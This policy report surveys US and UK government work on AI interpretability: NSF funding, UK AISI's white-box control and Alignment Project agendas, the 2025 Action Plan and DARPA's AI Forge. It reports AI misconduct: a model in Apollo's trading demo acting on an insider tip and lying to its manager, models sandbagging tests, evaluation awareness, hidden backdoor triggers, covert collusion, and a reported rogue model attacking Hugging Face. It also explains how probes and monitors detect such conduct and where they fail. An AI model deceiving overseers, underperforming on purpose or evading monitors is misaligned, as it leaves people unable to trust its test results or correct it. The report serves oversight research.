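Congress had put the word "interpretability" into law by January 2021, and NIST and the White House were both using it in the first half of 2023. Its use did not grow steadily, however, as the word is missing from the executive order of October 2023, the most important AI document of the period.

The money had a new purpose, but the amount was small. The $9 million for NDIF is less than the $11.1 million that DARPA spent on explainable AI in 2017 alone. NSF's safety programme was larger, but it covered many other subjects and part of its money was private. Neither the NDIF grant nor the safety programme came from an order by the White House or Congress to work on interpretability. They are better evidence that NSF's staff followed the research closely than that the government as a whole had decided to make interpretability a priority.

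The biggest change was in what interpretability meant. The 2023 research plan treated it as a way to help users understand a system, while the October 2024 memorandum treated it as research that security agencies could support to make AI safer. The exact date of this change is uncertain because the evidence is partly a sentence that doesn't define the word. NSF had already described the newer meaning in its 2023 call for proposals, so the idea seems to have spread within the government more than it arrived from outside in 2024.

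No federal agency yet had the specific job of advancing interpretability. NSF had chosen to fund some interpretability research, and the memorandum allowed other agencies to do the same.

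## What has the United Kingdom's AI institute done with interpretability?

The United Kingdom built a research institute inside government whose staff gradually took up interpretability, though no national plan assigned the subject to an agency. The body that became UK AISI wanted computing power for interpretability research as early as September 2023. By July 2025 the institute had a team studying the internal workings of models, mainly to find out whether they deliberately underperform in its tests.

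### Early mentions, 2023 and 2024

The British government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, to build a team that could assess the most advanced models. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department had only one researcher with experience of such models. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its staff needed computing power for "model fine-tuning, interpretability research, and more". This seems to be the earliest mention of interpretability in the institute's own documents.

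Hogarth gave a fuller reason in the second report, on 30 October. Researchers in companies had far more computing power than those in universities and government, and the Frontier AI Taskforce gave "large-scale interpretability experiments" as an example of what researchers outside companies were missing. The University of Bristol was about to host Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips. Computing power matters more for interpretability than for ordinary testing, because researchers usually have to run a model themselves to see its activations. Both passages count only as mentions, because the Taskforce did not commit anyone to the research.

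The Taskforce also partnered with Apollo Research, which tests language models for deception and tries to interpret their inner workings. But Apollo's demonstration for the AI Safety Summit that November relied on observing a model's behaviour, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Apollo put a language model in charge of share trading at a fictional company and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70 per cent of the time and often denied it when its manager asked. It wrote out its reasoning in a private notepad, without which the researchers would have found the deception much harder to follow.

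The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it three functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research and sharing information. The paper doesn't mention interpretability, even among its examples of research. DSIT acknowledged that tests might never reveal the full limits of what a system can do, which would have been a natural reason to look inside models. DSIT may have left interpretability out because it wanted the institute to take on research that companies and universities were neglecting, and Anthropic already had an interpretability team.

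Interpretability became a stated aim in February 2024. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), the third progress report, promised basic safety research without naming any fields. Four days later, UK AISI listed "AI model explainability" among the areas of a new research effort, along with alignment, interventions on model behaviour, and techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities. "Explainability" suggests explanations for users, but the other areas are all technical safety research, so the institute probably meant what researchers call interpretability. If so, interpretability became a named priority in the UK nine months after the American research plan of May 2023. The British sentence is closer to the researchers' meaning than most of the American plan.

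The aim had little visible effect that year. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, but its *Fourth progress report*, published that month, is about tests, software for running them and international agreements, including the scientific report on AI safety that the institute coordinated.

In October 2024 UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the institute's methods, all of them black-box: automatically graded questions, tasks for AI agents, experts trying to get dangerous help from a model, and comparisons of people working with and without AI. The institute also said it needed companies to provide versions of models without the safety training, the ability to switch off safeguards, and permission to train models further, but it did not ask for weights or activations.

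In the same article, UK AISI noted that someone might in future manipulate an AI system to fail particular tests, so that its results would understate what it could do. This concern later led the institute to take up interpretability. UK AISI has a strong reason to care about such manipulation because its main product is test results.

### A tool in the research agenda of May 2025

UK AISI began to plan for white-box methods in early 2025, suggesting in March that future ways of controlling AI systems "might include white-box techniques such as linear probes". Its *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May, describes ten areas of work, from cyber misuse to alignment. Interpretability is not one of them and appears only as a tool for other aims.

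The autonomous systems team was already investigating probes that detect deception, as a way to catch models that deliberately underperform. It planned to compare them with black-box methods because it expected each to have advantages in different situations. The control team thought probes might serve as monitors. It also considered activation steering as a way to stop several AI systems from secretly working together.

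The word "interpretability" appears only under alignment, in connection with two problems. The first arises in reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for good actions. Training can't reward the best action if the model never tries it, and UK AISI hoped that interpretability and learning theory could help guarantee that models try enough actions. The second problem, known as eliciting bad contexts, is finding situations in which a model would behave maliciously. UK AISI valued this problem partly because it would give interpretability researchers a limited goal that contributes to safety "without requiring full neural network decompilation", meaning a complete account of what the network computes.

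Treating interpretability as a tool ties the research to questions that testers need to answer, and the institute can drop a probe if a simpler method works better. But it leaves nobody responsible for improving the tools, and the institute might wait for companies to do it. On the five levels used here, the passages on interpretability count as a stated aim. The work on probes ranks higher, as a staffed activity, though UK AISI did not call it interpretability.

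### The White Box Control Team

UK AISI announced its White Box Control Team on 10 July 2025, according to its dated list of posts, about two weeks before the White House published the AI Action Plan. The team first studied sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms in a test. For example, a model that could help a novice break into a company's network might give clumsy answers when tested. The government would then think the model safer than it is, and its developer might release it with too few precautions. UK AISI pointed out that a deliberate failure can look just like an honest mistake, even when testers can read the model's reasoning. White-box methods suit this problem because the difference may be visible only in the model's activations.

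In the team's first experiments, probes detected sandbagging very well in a small model doing simple tasks, but both probes and black-box monitors did worse with a larger model and harder tasks. In a later exercise, UK AISI tested ten detection methods, including white-box ones, "with mixed success".

These results don't show that models sandbag on their own initiative, because the researchers told the models to underperform in the first experiments and trained them to do so in the later exercise. The team also searched the transcripts of the institute's past tests for open reasoning about underperforming and found none. That is reassuring, but the search could only find models that wrote down their intention.

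The first experiments used two Meta language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The institute can test unreleased models from the leading companies, but its published white-box work, like NDIF's, began with models anyone can download.

Bloom and Cooney modelled *White Box Control at UK AISI* on updates from the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which share unfinished work, and asked readers to treat it like a colleague's lab notes. In the same update, Bloom and Taylor dated the start of the sandbagging work to early 2025, so the institute had staff on it months before it announced its own team.

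### What the Alignment Project wants to find out

In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The Project's research agenda treats interpretability as a separate field and covers it on its own page, UK AISI's *Interpretability*, which divides the subject into four areas. Researchers could apply for money to work on these areas, which makes the Project the closest British equivalent of the programme that the White House asked for.

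UK AISI wants to know whether people can tell when an AI system is lying, and whether a method that works on today's models will work on later ones. One open problem is what a lie detector detects. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a discontinued kettle is still in stock, it may be working from an old catalogue, in which case the statement is false but not a lie. It may instead have the current catalogue and be trying to make a sale, or it may be repeating what the customer already thinks.

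The activations could therefore reflect the falsity of the statement, the model's confidence in it, the customer's opinion or an intention to mislead. If researchers train a probe only on plain truths and plain lies, several of these change together, and the probe can score well by detecting the wrong one. UK AISI asks in particular whether researchers looking for the model's own belief might instead find its representation of the user's belief. A model's "belief" here means whatever internal representation of the facts guides its answers. Examples that separate the possibilities, such as a true statement chosen to mislead, would help. But researchers can't label such examples correctly without knowing what the model believes, which is what they are trying to measure.

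The institute also proposes combining probes with interrogation, and knew of no earlier work on this. An investigator might ask a coding model whether it changed a test file, and read its activations as it answers. The question limits the answer to one specific claim, and the activations might reveal a lie even when the answer is convincing.

**Methods for future models.** Current tools require a lot of resources, have known faults, and may not suit future models. For example, sparse autoencoders can learn features with "holes", where a feature that seems to represent cities may not activate on Paris.

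This happens because the training objective penalises the total strength of the active features. Suppose the activations for "Paris" are the sum of two perpendicular arrows of length 1, one meaning "city" and the other meaning everything particular to Paris. Training usually fixes the length of each feature's own arrow at 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each arrow rebuilds the activations perfectly, with a total strength of 2. A single Paris feature pointing halfway between the two arrows also rebuilds the activations perfectly, but with a strength of only √2 (about 1.4), the length of the diagonal. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the general "city" feature no longer responds to Paris.

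This would matter little for cities, but a researcher might rely on a feature she has labelled "deception". If a common form of deception has its own feature, the general feature could fail to activate on that form, and she would not notice the failure from the examples that do activate it.

UK AISI also worries that if future models do much of their reasoning in internal states, researchers may no longer be able to label features by the words that activate them. The models' concepts may be unfamiliar to people as well. The institute suggests trying interpretability tools on chess programs that play better than any person and on models trained on biological data. Chess seems a particularly good test because researchers can check whether a concept with no human name helps the program win.

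With white-box access, researchers can change a model's internal representations as well as read them, but UK AISI does not consider any of the methods so far a reliable, central technique. It would like to use such methods to edit a model's beliefs directly and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Testers can stage a situation to see whether a model would sabotage safety research if nobody were checking, but good behaviour means little if the model has worked out that it is in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If they can find its internal representation, they can suppress it and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves, it may have behaved well before only because it recognised the test, or the change may have disrupted some unrelated part of its computation. A sensible check would be to make equally large changes in random directions and see whether these cause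 the same misbehaviour.

UK AISI also suggests rewriting the text of the test, instead of changing the activations, until the model's representation of being tested is weak. This seems preferable where it works, because the model runs normally and testers learn which details had revealed the test. Another use is in testing whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons. Testers run these tests on models whose refusal training the developer has removed, but some refusals remain and can make a model look less capable than it is. Finer control over refusals would make the results more accurate.

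A model may behave well in thousands of tests but badly in a situation nobody thought to try, such as when an email mentions that the auditors have gone home. Testers can't try every possible text, so the institute wants to know whether the model itself contains enough information for researchers to construct the texts that would make it misbehave. It may not, because a model could in principle recognise a trigger without containing it, just as a website can check a password while storing only a scrambled version of it.

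In one approach, researchers look for a change to a model's activations that makes it misbehave, then search for a text that produces the same internal state. They can already search for text that strongly activates a given part of a network. UK AISI asks whether this method also works for sparse autoencoder features and steering directions, and whether researchers can keep the rest of the text intact. Otherwise, the search may return nonsense that no user would type. A realistic email would be far more useful, because developers could add it to the training data and teach the model to behave well there too.

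### The first grants, February 2026

UK AISI announced the Alignment Project's first grants, for 60 projects, on 19 February 2026. New partners joined at the same time, bringing the Project's total funding to £27 million. That is the size of the whole fund, not the sum of the 60 grants, which would have averaged £450,000 if they had used all of it. The total includes money from partners, so not all of it is British government spending.

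These totals cover all alignment research and do not include a count of how many of the 60 projects concern interpretability. NSF's $9 million grant for NDIF is worth about £7 million, so interpretability projects would have to receive roughly a quarter of the British fund to match it.

### The Model Transparency team

In mid-2026 the institute was recruiting for a team called Model Transparency, with applications due by 7 June. Joseph Bloom, who previously worked on white-box control, leads the team. Geoffrey Irving, who joined from Google DeepMind in 2024, advises it. UK AISI's job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists the sandbagging exercise among the team's recent work, so Model Transparency is probably the White Box Control Team with a wider remit. The institute has since moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, according to its government page.

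The team aims to keep tests and monitoring reliable as models become less transparent. UK AISI gives three reasons this might happen: models may detect that they are being tested, their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached an answer, and new designs may make them harder to monitor. The team shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and allied governments, and reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe.

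Most of the successful applicants could expect to earn between £85,000 and £95,000 a year. Hogarth had admitted in 2023 that the government could not match what companies paid AI researchers and would have to attract them with its mission.

Interpretability is now one of several methods. One of the four example projects in the advertisement is mainly about model internals. It would look for misalignment that behaviour alone does not reveal, using probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another project, on research software, includes tools for mechanistic interpretability. A third would compare how well people can monitor the written reasoning of models from several companies, using records available to the institute but not to most outside researchers. If written reasoning proves to be a reliable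 guide to what models are doing, the team will need interpretability less.

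## What did America's AI Action Plan ask for, and where did the request come from?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommended a DARPA-led research programme on interpretability, priority for the subject in the next national AI research strategy, and a hackathon. The plan justified this on the grounds that unpredictable AI is hard to use where lives depend on it, above all in defence. Several groups had asked for interpretability research in a public consultation that closed in March, but the published texts don't show whose advice, if any, the White House took.

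### Why the White House wanted interpretability

The White House placed interpretability under one of fifteen headings in the plan's first part, "Accelerate AI Innovation". Neighbouring headings cover subjects such as scientific datasets and the use of AI in government, while a separate part covers diplomacy and security. This placement suggests that the administration saw interpretability mainly as a way to increase the use of AI.

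In the text that AGORA reproduces, the White House began by acknowledging that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are poorly understood. Engineers know roughly how a large language model works, but they often can't explain why it produced a particular output, which makes it hard to predict what a given system will do. The White House concluded that this unpredictability can make it hard to use advanced AI in defence, national security "or other applications where lives are at stake".

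Suppose an army medical unit wants a model to suggest which casualties to evacuate first. The model did well on 500 past cases, but nobody knows whether it relied on the wounds or on how the medics wrote their notes. If it relied on the notes, it could fail as soon as a medic with a different writing style arrives. The unit would know whether to expect this failure if it knew how the model reached its past suggestions.

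The argument is weakest in its step from explanation to prediction. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, because they had seen its effects in many patients. Wide testing can likewise make an unexplained AI system fairly predictable, and the White House recommended more testing under the next heading of its plan. But tests are a weaker guide in war, where conditions keep changing. Interpretability could help most there, although explaining one output doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of the next.

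The plan's reasoning was much the same as DARPA's for explainable AI (XAI) in 2016. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress had set up, warned that if AI systems were unpredictable, leaders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them. The commission also recommended more federal research money for interpretability, according to *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a June 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, by contrast, had presented interpretability as part of AI safety research. The White House did not mention deception by AI systems in the plan's passage on interpretability, although that danger had led UK AISI to look inside models.

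The White House didn't define interpretability either. Its remark about "inner workings" suggests research on what a network computes, but its remark about unexplained outputs could equally cover XAI methods, so DARPA was free to fund both kinds of work. The passage also doesn't define "control". Researchers usually use the word for measures that keep a system safe even if it tries to get around them, but the White House may only have meant that people should be able to steer a system.

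### The three recommended actions

The programme that DARPA was to lead with NSF and CAISI covered interpretability, control systems and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working correctly when someone feeds it inputs designed to make it fail. The White House didn't say how much effort each subject should get, so DARPA could have spent nearly everything on robustness and still have followed the recommendation. The White House asked for a "technology development program", which suggests tools that agencies could soon use, but it argued that the country needed "fundamental breakthroughs", which DARPA can't schedule the way it can schedule work on a tool.

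The White House also wanted to "prioritize fundamental advancements" in the same three subjects in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan. It assigned that plan to OSTP, the White House science office, under a different heading. OSTP had opened a separate consultation on the plan on 29 April, according to a client alert on Mondaq. OSTP wanted to focus on research that companies were unlikely to do because it might not bring "immediate commercial returns". Interpretability fits that description only partly, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had interpretability teams.

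A place in the strategy does not by itself pay for any research. The writer of the Federation of American Scientists memo, a fellow in one of its policy programmes, described how the money could follow:

1. The National Science and Technology Council names interpretability as a strategic priority.
2. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending for the president, tells agencies to align their budgets with the strategy.
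3. Agencies such as DARPA and NSF write budget requests to match.
4. Congress reviews the requests and approves the money.
5. The agencies launch grants, prizes or other schemes.

The Action Plan's recommendation comes before all these steps, and interpretability could be dropped at any of them, for instance if an agency prioritized other subjects in its request.

The White House named the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners for the hackathon, but put none of them in charge. They were to recruit people from American universities to test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". A hackathon is a short event, often a weekend, where teams work intensively on a problem. It suits the search for security flaws, because a team only has to make the system fail once. A team is much less likely to find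 out in a weekend how a model computes its answers. This recommendation is closer to the red-teaming in Biden's executive order than to interpretability research.

The White House set no funding amount, deadline or measure of success for any of the three recommended actions. Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge, their programme for the first recommendation, in June 2026, about eleven months after the plan.

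The White House also did not specify which models the researchers would study. Elsewhere in the plan, it acknowledged that academic research often relies on access to a model's weights and training data, and it encouraged developers to publish their weights. But it considered whether to publish fundamentally the developer's decision, so the plan did nothing to give outside researchers access to closed models.

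### Who asked for interpretability in the consultation?

OSTP opened the consultation on the Action Plan on 6 February 2025 and accepted comments until 15 March. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, made a "National Initiative for AI Explainability" the first recommendation in its *Securing American AI Leadership*. Explainability is the older word, but the federation wanted something close to interpretability. The initiative would "map the inner workings of advanced AI systems", and the federation cited mechanistic interpretability as a field that had made promising progress. It also wanted research into which explanations are most useful to which users, as DARPA had in its XAI programme.

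The federation treated that programme as the precedent and wanted DARPA to lead the new research. NIST would write standards, NSF would fund universities, the Department of Energy would contribute computing resources, and OSTP would coordinate the work. The president would start the initiative with an executive order and ask Congress for several years of funding.

The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington innovation policy think tank, made interpretability the first of its proposed research "moonshots". Its reasons were the closest to those the White House later gave. It argued that poor reliability was slowing military use of AI, since current systems "lack transparency into their internal decision-making processes" and can behave unexpectedly in new environments. It also expected interpretability to help find hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave in response to a particular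 trigger.

The think tank wanted the defence and intelligence agencies to specify what kinds of interpretability they needed. The government could then offer prizes, for example for finding the circuits in a network that carry out a task, or promise in advance to buy any solution that met its criteria. The government would mostly be paying for results, which makes sense when nobody knows which method will work, but a small research group may not be able to afford to do the work before any prize is paid. Fist, the think tank's director of emerging technology policy, repeated the request on 8 April at a House hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (Fist, 2025).

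Both organisations compared the effort they wanted with the Human Genome Project, the international programme that read nearly all of human DNA by 2003. The comparison conveys the scale, but the genome project had a clear endpoint of about three billion letters, and the genome did not change while scientists were reading it. Interpretability researchers have no agreed test of when they have understood a model, and developers release new models every few months. The think tank's proposal to let agencies set the criteria partly addresses the first problem but not the second.

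In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argued that American secrecy was holding back American science. Researchers who studied "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in a long internal monologue before answering, were concentrating on DeepSeek's R1. They chose it over OpenAI's better models because DeepSeek had published its weights and OpenAI had not.

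They wanted a standard that would let outsiders study a model without copying it. The standard would extend the approach of Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to closed models, with a limit on how much researchers could download. They also wanted a working group at NIST on interpretability and control standards, lasting funding for projects such as NDIF, and computing power set aside for interpretability research.

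Bau and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since Bau directs NDIF and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research. Their claim that the right tools could put any "cognitive mystery" within human reach goes well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. But their proposal addressed a real obstacle that the White House did not address.

Other respondents paid interpretability less attention. Mark Kennedy, in a submission on the Boston Global Forum's website, asked for investment in "AI interpretability and value alignment". A joint response from Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centred AI, and two other Stanford centres mentioned interpretability once, as an example of what federally funded research can improve. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, asked for breakthroughs in "the science of AI reliability"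 and a stronger US AI Safety Institute, but did not ask for interpretability by name. It argued that businesses will fully adopt AI only when it reliably avoids major errors.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) asked for some research of this kind without calling it interpretability. It proposed research centres in the Energy Department's national laboratories that would study explainability, among other subjects. It also listed priorities for federal research, including how language models learn from examples in a prompt. One of the papers it cited there, by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, is a well-known work of mechanistic interpretability.

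Just Security noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took part. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* article summarizes Google's and Anthropic's requests without mentioning interpretability. This is weak evidence that Anthropic did not make interpretability a main request, because a summary can easily leave out a sentence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay on the urgency of interpretability in April 2025, after the consultation had closed.

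### Did the White House act on these requests?

The passage in the Action Plan resembles several of the submissions. The Federation of American Scientists wanted DARPA to lead, and the Institute for Progress stressed military use. Bau and colleagues paired interpretability with control. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the next national research strategy to include its list of AI security priorities. The closest match is the federation's June memo, which proposed research agreements between companies, interpretability organisations and federal bodies such as DARPA, NSF and CAISI. The White House named the same three bodies six weeks later.

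The resemblances do not prove influence. DARPA had run the XAI programme, NSF was funding NDIF and CAISI tested models, so an official who had read none of the submissions might well have chosen the same three. The argument about military use was also years old. The evidence would be stronger if the White House had adopted an idea that only one group had proposed, but it adopted none of the more distinctive proposals, such as the genome-scale project, the prizes, the NIST working group or the standard for access to closed models.

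The plan also left out the memo's proposal on procurement. Under that proposal, agencies buying AI for high-stakes uses would have favoured more interpretable systems by counting a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. The memo acknowledged that nobody yet had a good way to rank systems by interpretability, which may be reason enough to omit the proposal.

The Institute for Progress, Bau and colleagues, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy all stated in their submissions that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution", so the lack of credit in the plan is not evidence against their influence.

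Kratsios's public statements don't settle where the request came from. The June memo cites a speech in which he called for creative ways to fund research, but he was talking about funding science, and his timetable of six to twelve months applied to the whole plan. It seems most likely that officials already knew of interpretability and that the submissions made it easier to include, but this is an inference from the dates and the wording.

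### How outside groups reacted

In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, published the following week, the Federation of American Scientists welcomed the attention to interpretability as "a promising step". But it warned that the plan would "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines", and pointed out that the administration was making deep cuts to government budgets and staff. The staff cuts mattered because the programme would need people at the agencies to choose projects and check the results. The federation described its own proposals as a roadmap for interpretability but did not claim that the White House had followed them. It did note that another part of the plan "closely mirrors" one of its recommendations.

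Americans for Responsible Innovation was more enthusiastic, describing a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as "at the heart" of the plan. That is generous, since the call was one of fifteen headings in the first part and had no money attached. Bullock (2025) was more cautious in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI on the day the plan was published. He thought the plan's value would depend on executive orders and on what the agencies did, and his first highlight was the government's testing of advanced models for national security risks.

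Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) acknowledges that the plan covers some aspects of the "black box" problem, but objects that it doesn't address how artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or far exceed human abilities, would make the problem worse. The objection is fair, because the plan's passage on the problem describes only the systems of "today". A research programme could still study newer models as they appear, but researchers may need different methods if those models reason in ways that people can't follow. Unlike the White House, UK AISI had begun to plan for that possibility.

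The Federation of American Scientists also found a gap in the White House's demand that the government buy language models only from developers who ensure their models are "free from top-down ideological bias". The federation pointed out that the phrase has no standard definition, and that choices about training data, later adjustments and standing instructions all affect a model's outputs in poorly understood ways. It wanted the government to make systems more transparent and explainable instead. Interpretability research might help, for instance by letting an agency check whether a developer has trained a political slant into a model, but the White House justified the research only by the need for predictable systems.

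## What has the United States done since the Action Plan?

In June 2026, DARPA acted on one of the plan's three recommendations on interpretability by launching AI Forge, a research programme developed jointly with NSF. OSTP apparently has not published the research strategy that was supposed to give interpretability priority, and it is unclear whether any agency held the recommended hackathon. AI Forge had no active projects in August 2026, and DARPA does not seem to have announced an award by early November.

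### The research strategy and the hackathon

OSTP began work on the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan before the White House published the Action Plan. The public could comment until 29 May 2025, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), a notice from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. The government wanted to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 plan and map out federal research for the next three to five years.

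The new plan still seemed to be missing in August 2026, when Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, wrote that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, most likely meaning this one. That month the White House released its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which readers could easily mistake for the plan. The strategy covers research for the armed forces and homeland defence, and makes AI and autonomy one of three battlefield priorities. Congress requires such a document after each National Security Strategy, so it doesn't replace the AI research plan.

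The delay matters because the strategy was supposed to influence budgets. The Federation of American Scientists had described how a priority in the strategy could lead to budget requests and then to grants. By August 2026 the White House had already set its research budget priorities for fiscal year 2028 in a separate memorandum. If OSTP has not published the strategy, officials can't cite it when they request money for interpretability in 2028. The latest strategy would still be the 2023 one, which mostly treated interpretability as a way to help users.

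The hackathon is harder to trace. DARPA and NSF did not mention it when they announced AI Forge. But the White House named several agencies without putting any in charge, and one of them could have held a weekend event with little publicity.

Some of the testing the White House wanted from the hackathon has taken place through CAISI, the testing centre at NIST. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that evaluators could see what a model could do. These agreements may well find more security flaws than a hackathon would, but they don't involve the university teams the White House wanted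 to recruit.

Interpretability researchers may also have benefited from a part of the Action Plan that does not mention them. The White House wanted to build on the National AI Research Resource, through which agencies and companies give academics computing power and other resources. The program has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF figures cited in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. These totals do not show how many of the teams studied interpretability.

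### How DARPA chose the problems

DARPA held a workshop for AI Forge in January 2026, six months after the Action Plan. Eight leading AI companies attended, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA reported that the attendees agreed on a list of research challenges, and that it had also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan. It did not mention any university researchers attending, although universities are to do the research. The agencies know best what they need, but academics would have a better idea of which problems a small team can solve.

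DARPA and NSF published the list of 15 challenges on 1 June 2026, with five each for interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. They gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which it took as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. The responses show that many universities would like the money, but describing existing skills takes little effort and commits nobody to anything.

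DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that national security agencies need research that companies neglect because it has no immediate commercial payoff. The argument is convincing for some of the challenges, such as stopping an AI agent from carrying secrets between systems with different classification levels, but less so for interpretability, which some of the companies already study. DARPA says the programme will complement commercial work instead of duplicating it, and hopes that early results will persuade companies to invest more of their own money.

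Matthew Marge, the programme manager, gave another reason in DARPA's launch statement. He said some research needs both the companies' computing power and universities' deep, specialised work, and neither side can easily do it alone. NSF had funded the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) for much the same reason.

### How a university gets the money

AI Forge funds short university projects called Project Ventures. The June announcement invited projects of about $750,000 to $3 million, or more, lasting up to a year. The first round had a lower limit of $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, with computing costs counted separately. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the programme's website, describes the process:

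1. A university joins the AI Forge forum, and Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the competition, sends members a call for proposals.
2. A team submits a summary of up to five pages on one of the challenges.
3. The AI Forge Governing Council chooses some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
4. The council makes its final selection after the presentations.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each successful university.
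6. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

Each university may submit only one proposal per round, on a single challenge. If a university sends several, Riverside Research will evaluate only the first valid one. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and adversarial robustness therefore has to choose between them. MIT, Berkeley and Northeastern, the home of NDIF, are members of the forum and could face this choice.

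Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents and spend at least a fifth of their time on the work. Other foreign researchers can take part with government approval. The government expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so interpretability researchers outside the armed forces could also use the tools developed for this military programme.

A year is short for this kind of research, and DARPA offered four-year contracts in its explainable AI (XAI) programme. Short projects let DARPA change direction as models change, and it plans a new round about every six months. But a team that must show results within 12 months will probably improve a method it already has. Such work is more likely to produce the tools the White House asked for than the breakthroughs it also wanted.

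DARPA did not announce a total budget at the launch. In its June request for information, it said it expected to make "several" awards a year across all the challenges. If it made six at the first round's limit, they would total $9 million a year before computing costs, and a third of that for interpretability would be about $3 million. The full $9 million would be less than DARPA spent on XAI in that programme's first year.

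In August 2026 GovSignals announced that the first round had closed. Its website then listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The council may have chosen winners since then, because contract negotiations come after selection. Even so, more than fifteen months after the Action Plan, the government has apparently not named any interpretability project funded through the programme.

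### The five interpretability challenges

DARPA calls its goal "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that personnel can use during a mission to judge a model's certainty and anticipate its failures. The agency wants researchers to evaluate their methods on realistic military tasks.

The first challenge is to find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decision. Suppose a model that analyzes satellite images predicts that a ship is about to leave port. Many current methods can show that the smoke above the funnel mattered, but this may only be a correlation. A researcher could test it by finding the activations that represent smoke, removing them and running the model again. If the prediction stays the same, something other than the smoke probably caused it.

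DARPA also wants researchers to be able to use such findings to predict a model's behaviour. If the model relies on smoke, it should miss ships whose funnels are under cloud, and the researcher can check this on new images. A successful prediction is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation alone. DARPA hopes researchers can use the same tools on models trained on scientific data, to extract concepts that scientists don't yet have.

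The second challenge is to explain, without access to the model's internals, failures that develop over a long series of actions. Suppose an AI agent misreads a part number on its second day of managing supplies and, as a result, orders the wrong spare parts on its ninth. Investigators could restart the recorded task at different points, correct one message at a time and see which correction prevents the wrong order. They would have to repeat each run many times, because the agent may act differently even when nothing has changed. DARPA also wants tools that monitor deployed systems continuously and keep records that investigators can verify.

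Experts still do much interpretability work by hand, and they can't keep up with the number of models in use. DARPA therefore wants systems that produce explanations automatically, adapt them to different users, and work on images, audio and sensor data as well as text. Such systems could write "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a model too much.

Suppose a language model has labelled one feature of a sparse autoencoder "requests for medical help". To test the label, a second model can read it and predict which new texts will activate the feature. If the predictions are poor, the label is wrong or too vague. Even if they are good, they show only that the label describes when the feature is active, so the researcher still has to change the feature to find out whether the model being studied uses it in a decision.

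**Agents.** The fourth challenge is to explain why an agent took a whole sequence of actions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides AI tools, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Explaining a single word in the model's output would hardly help investigators of such an attack, who would want to know where the goal came from and how it affected the agent's plans, memory and use of tools. DARPA suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, and for ways to trace unusual behaviour back to a particular part of the training.

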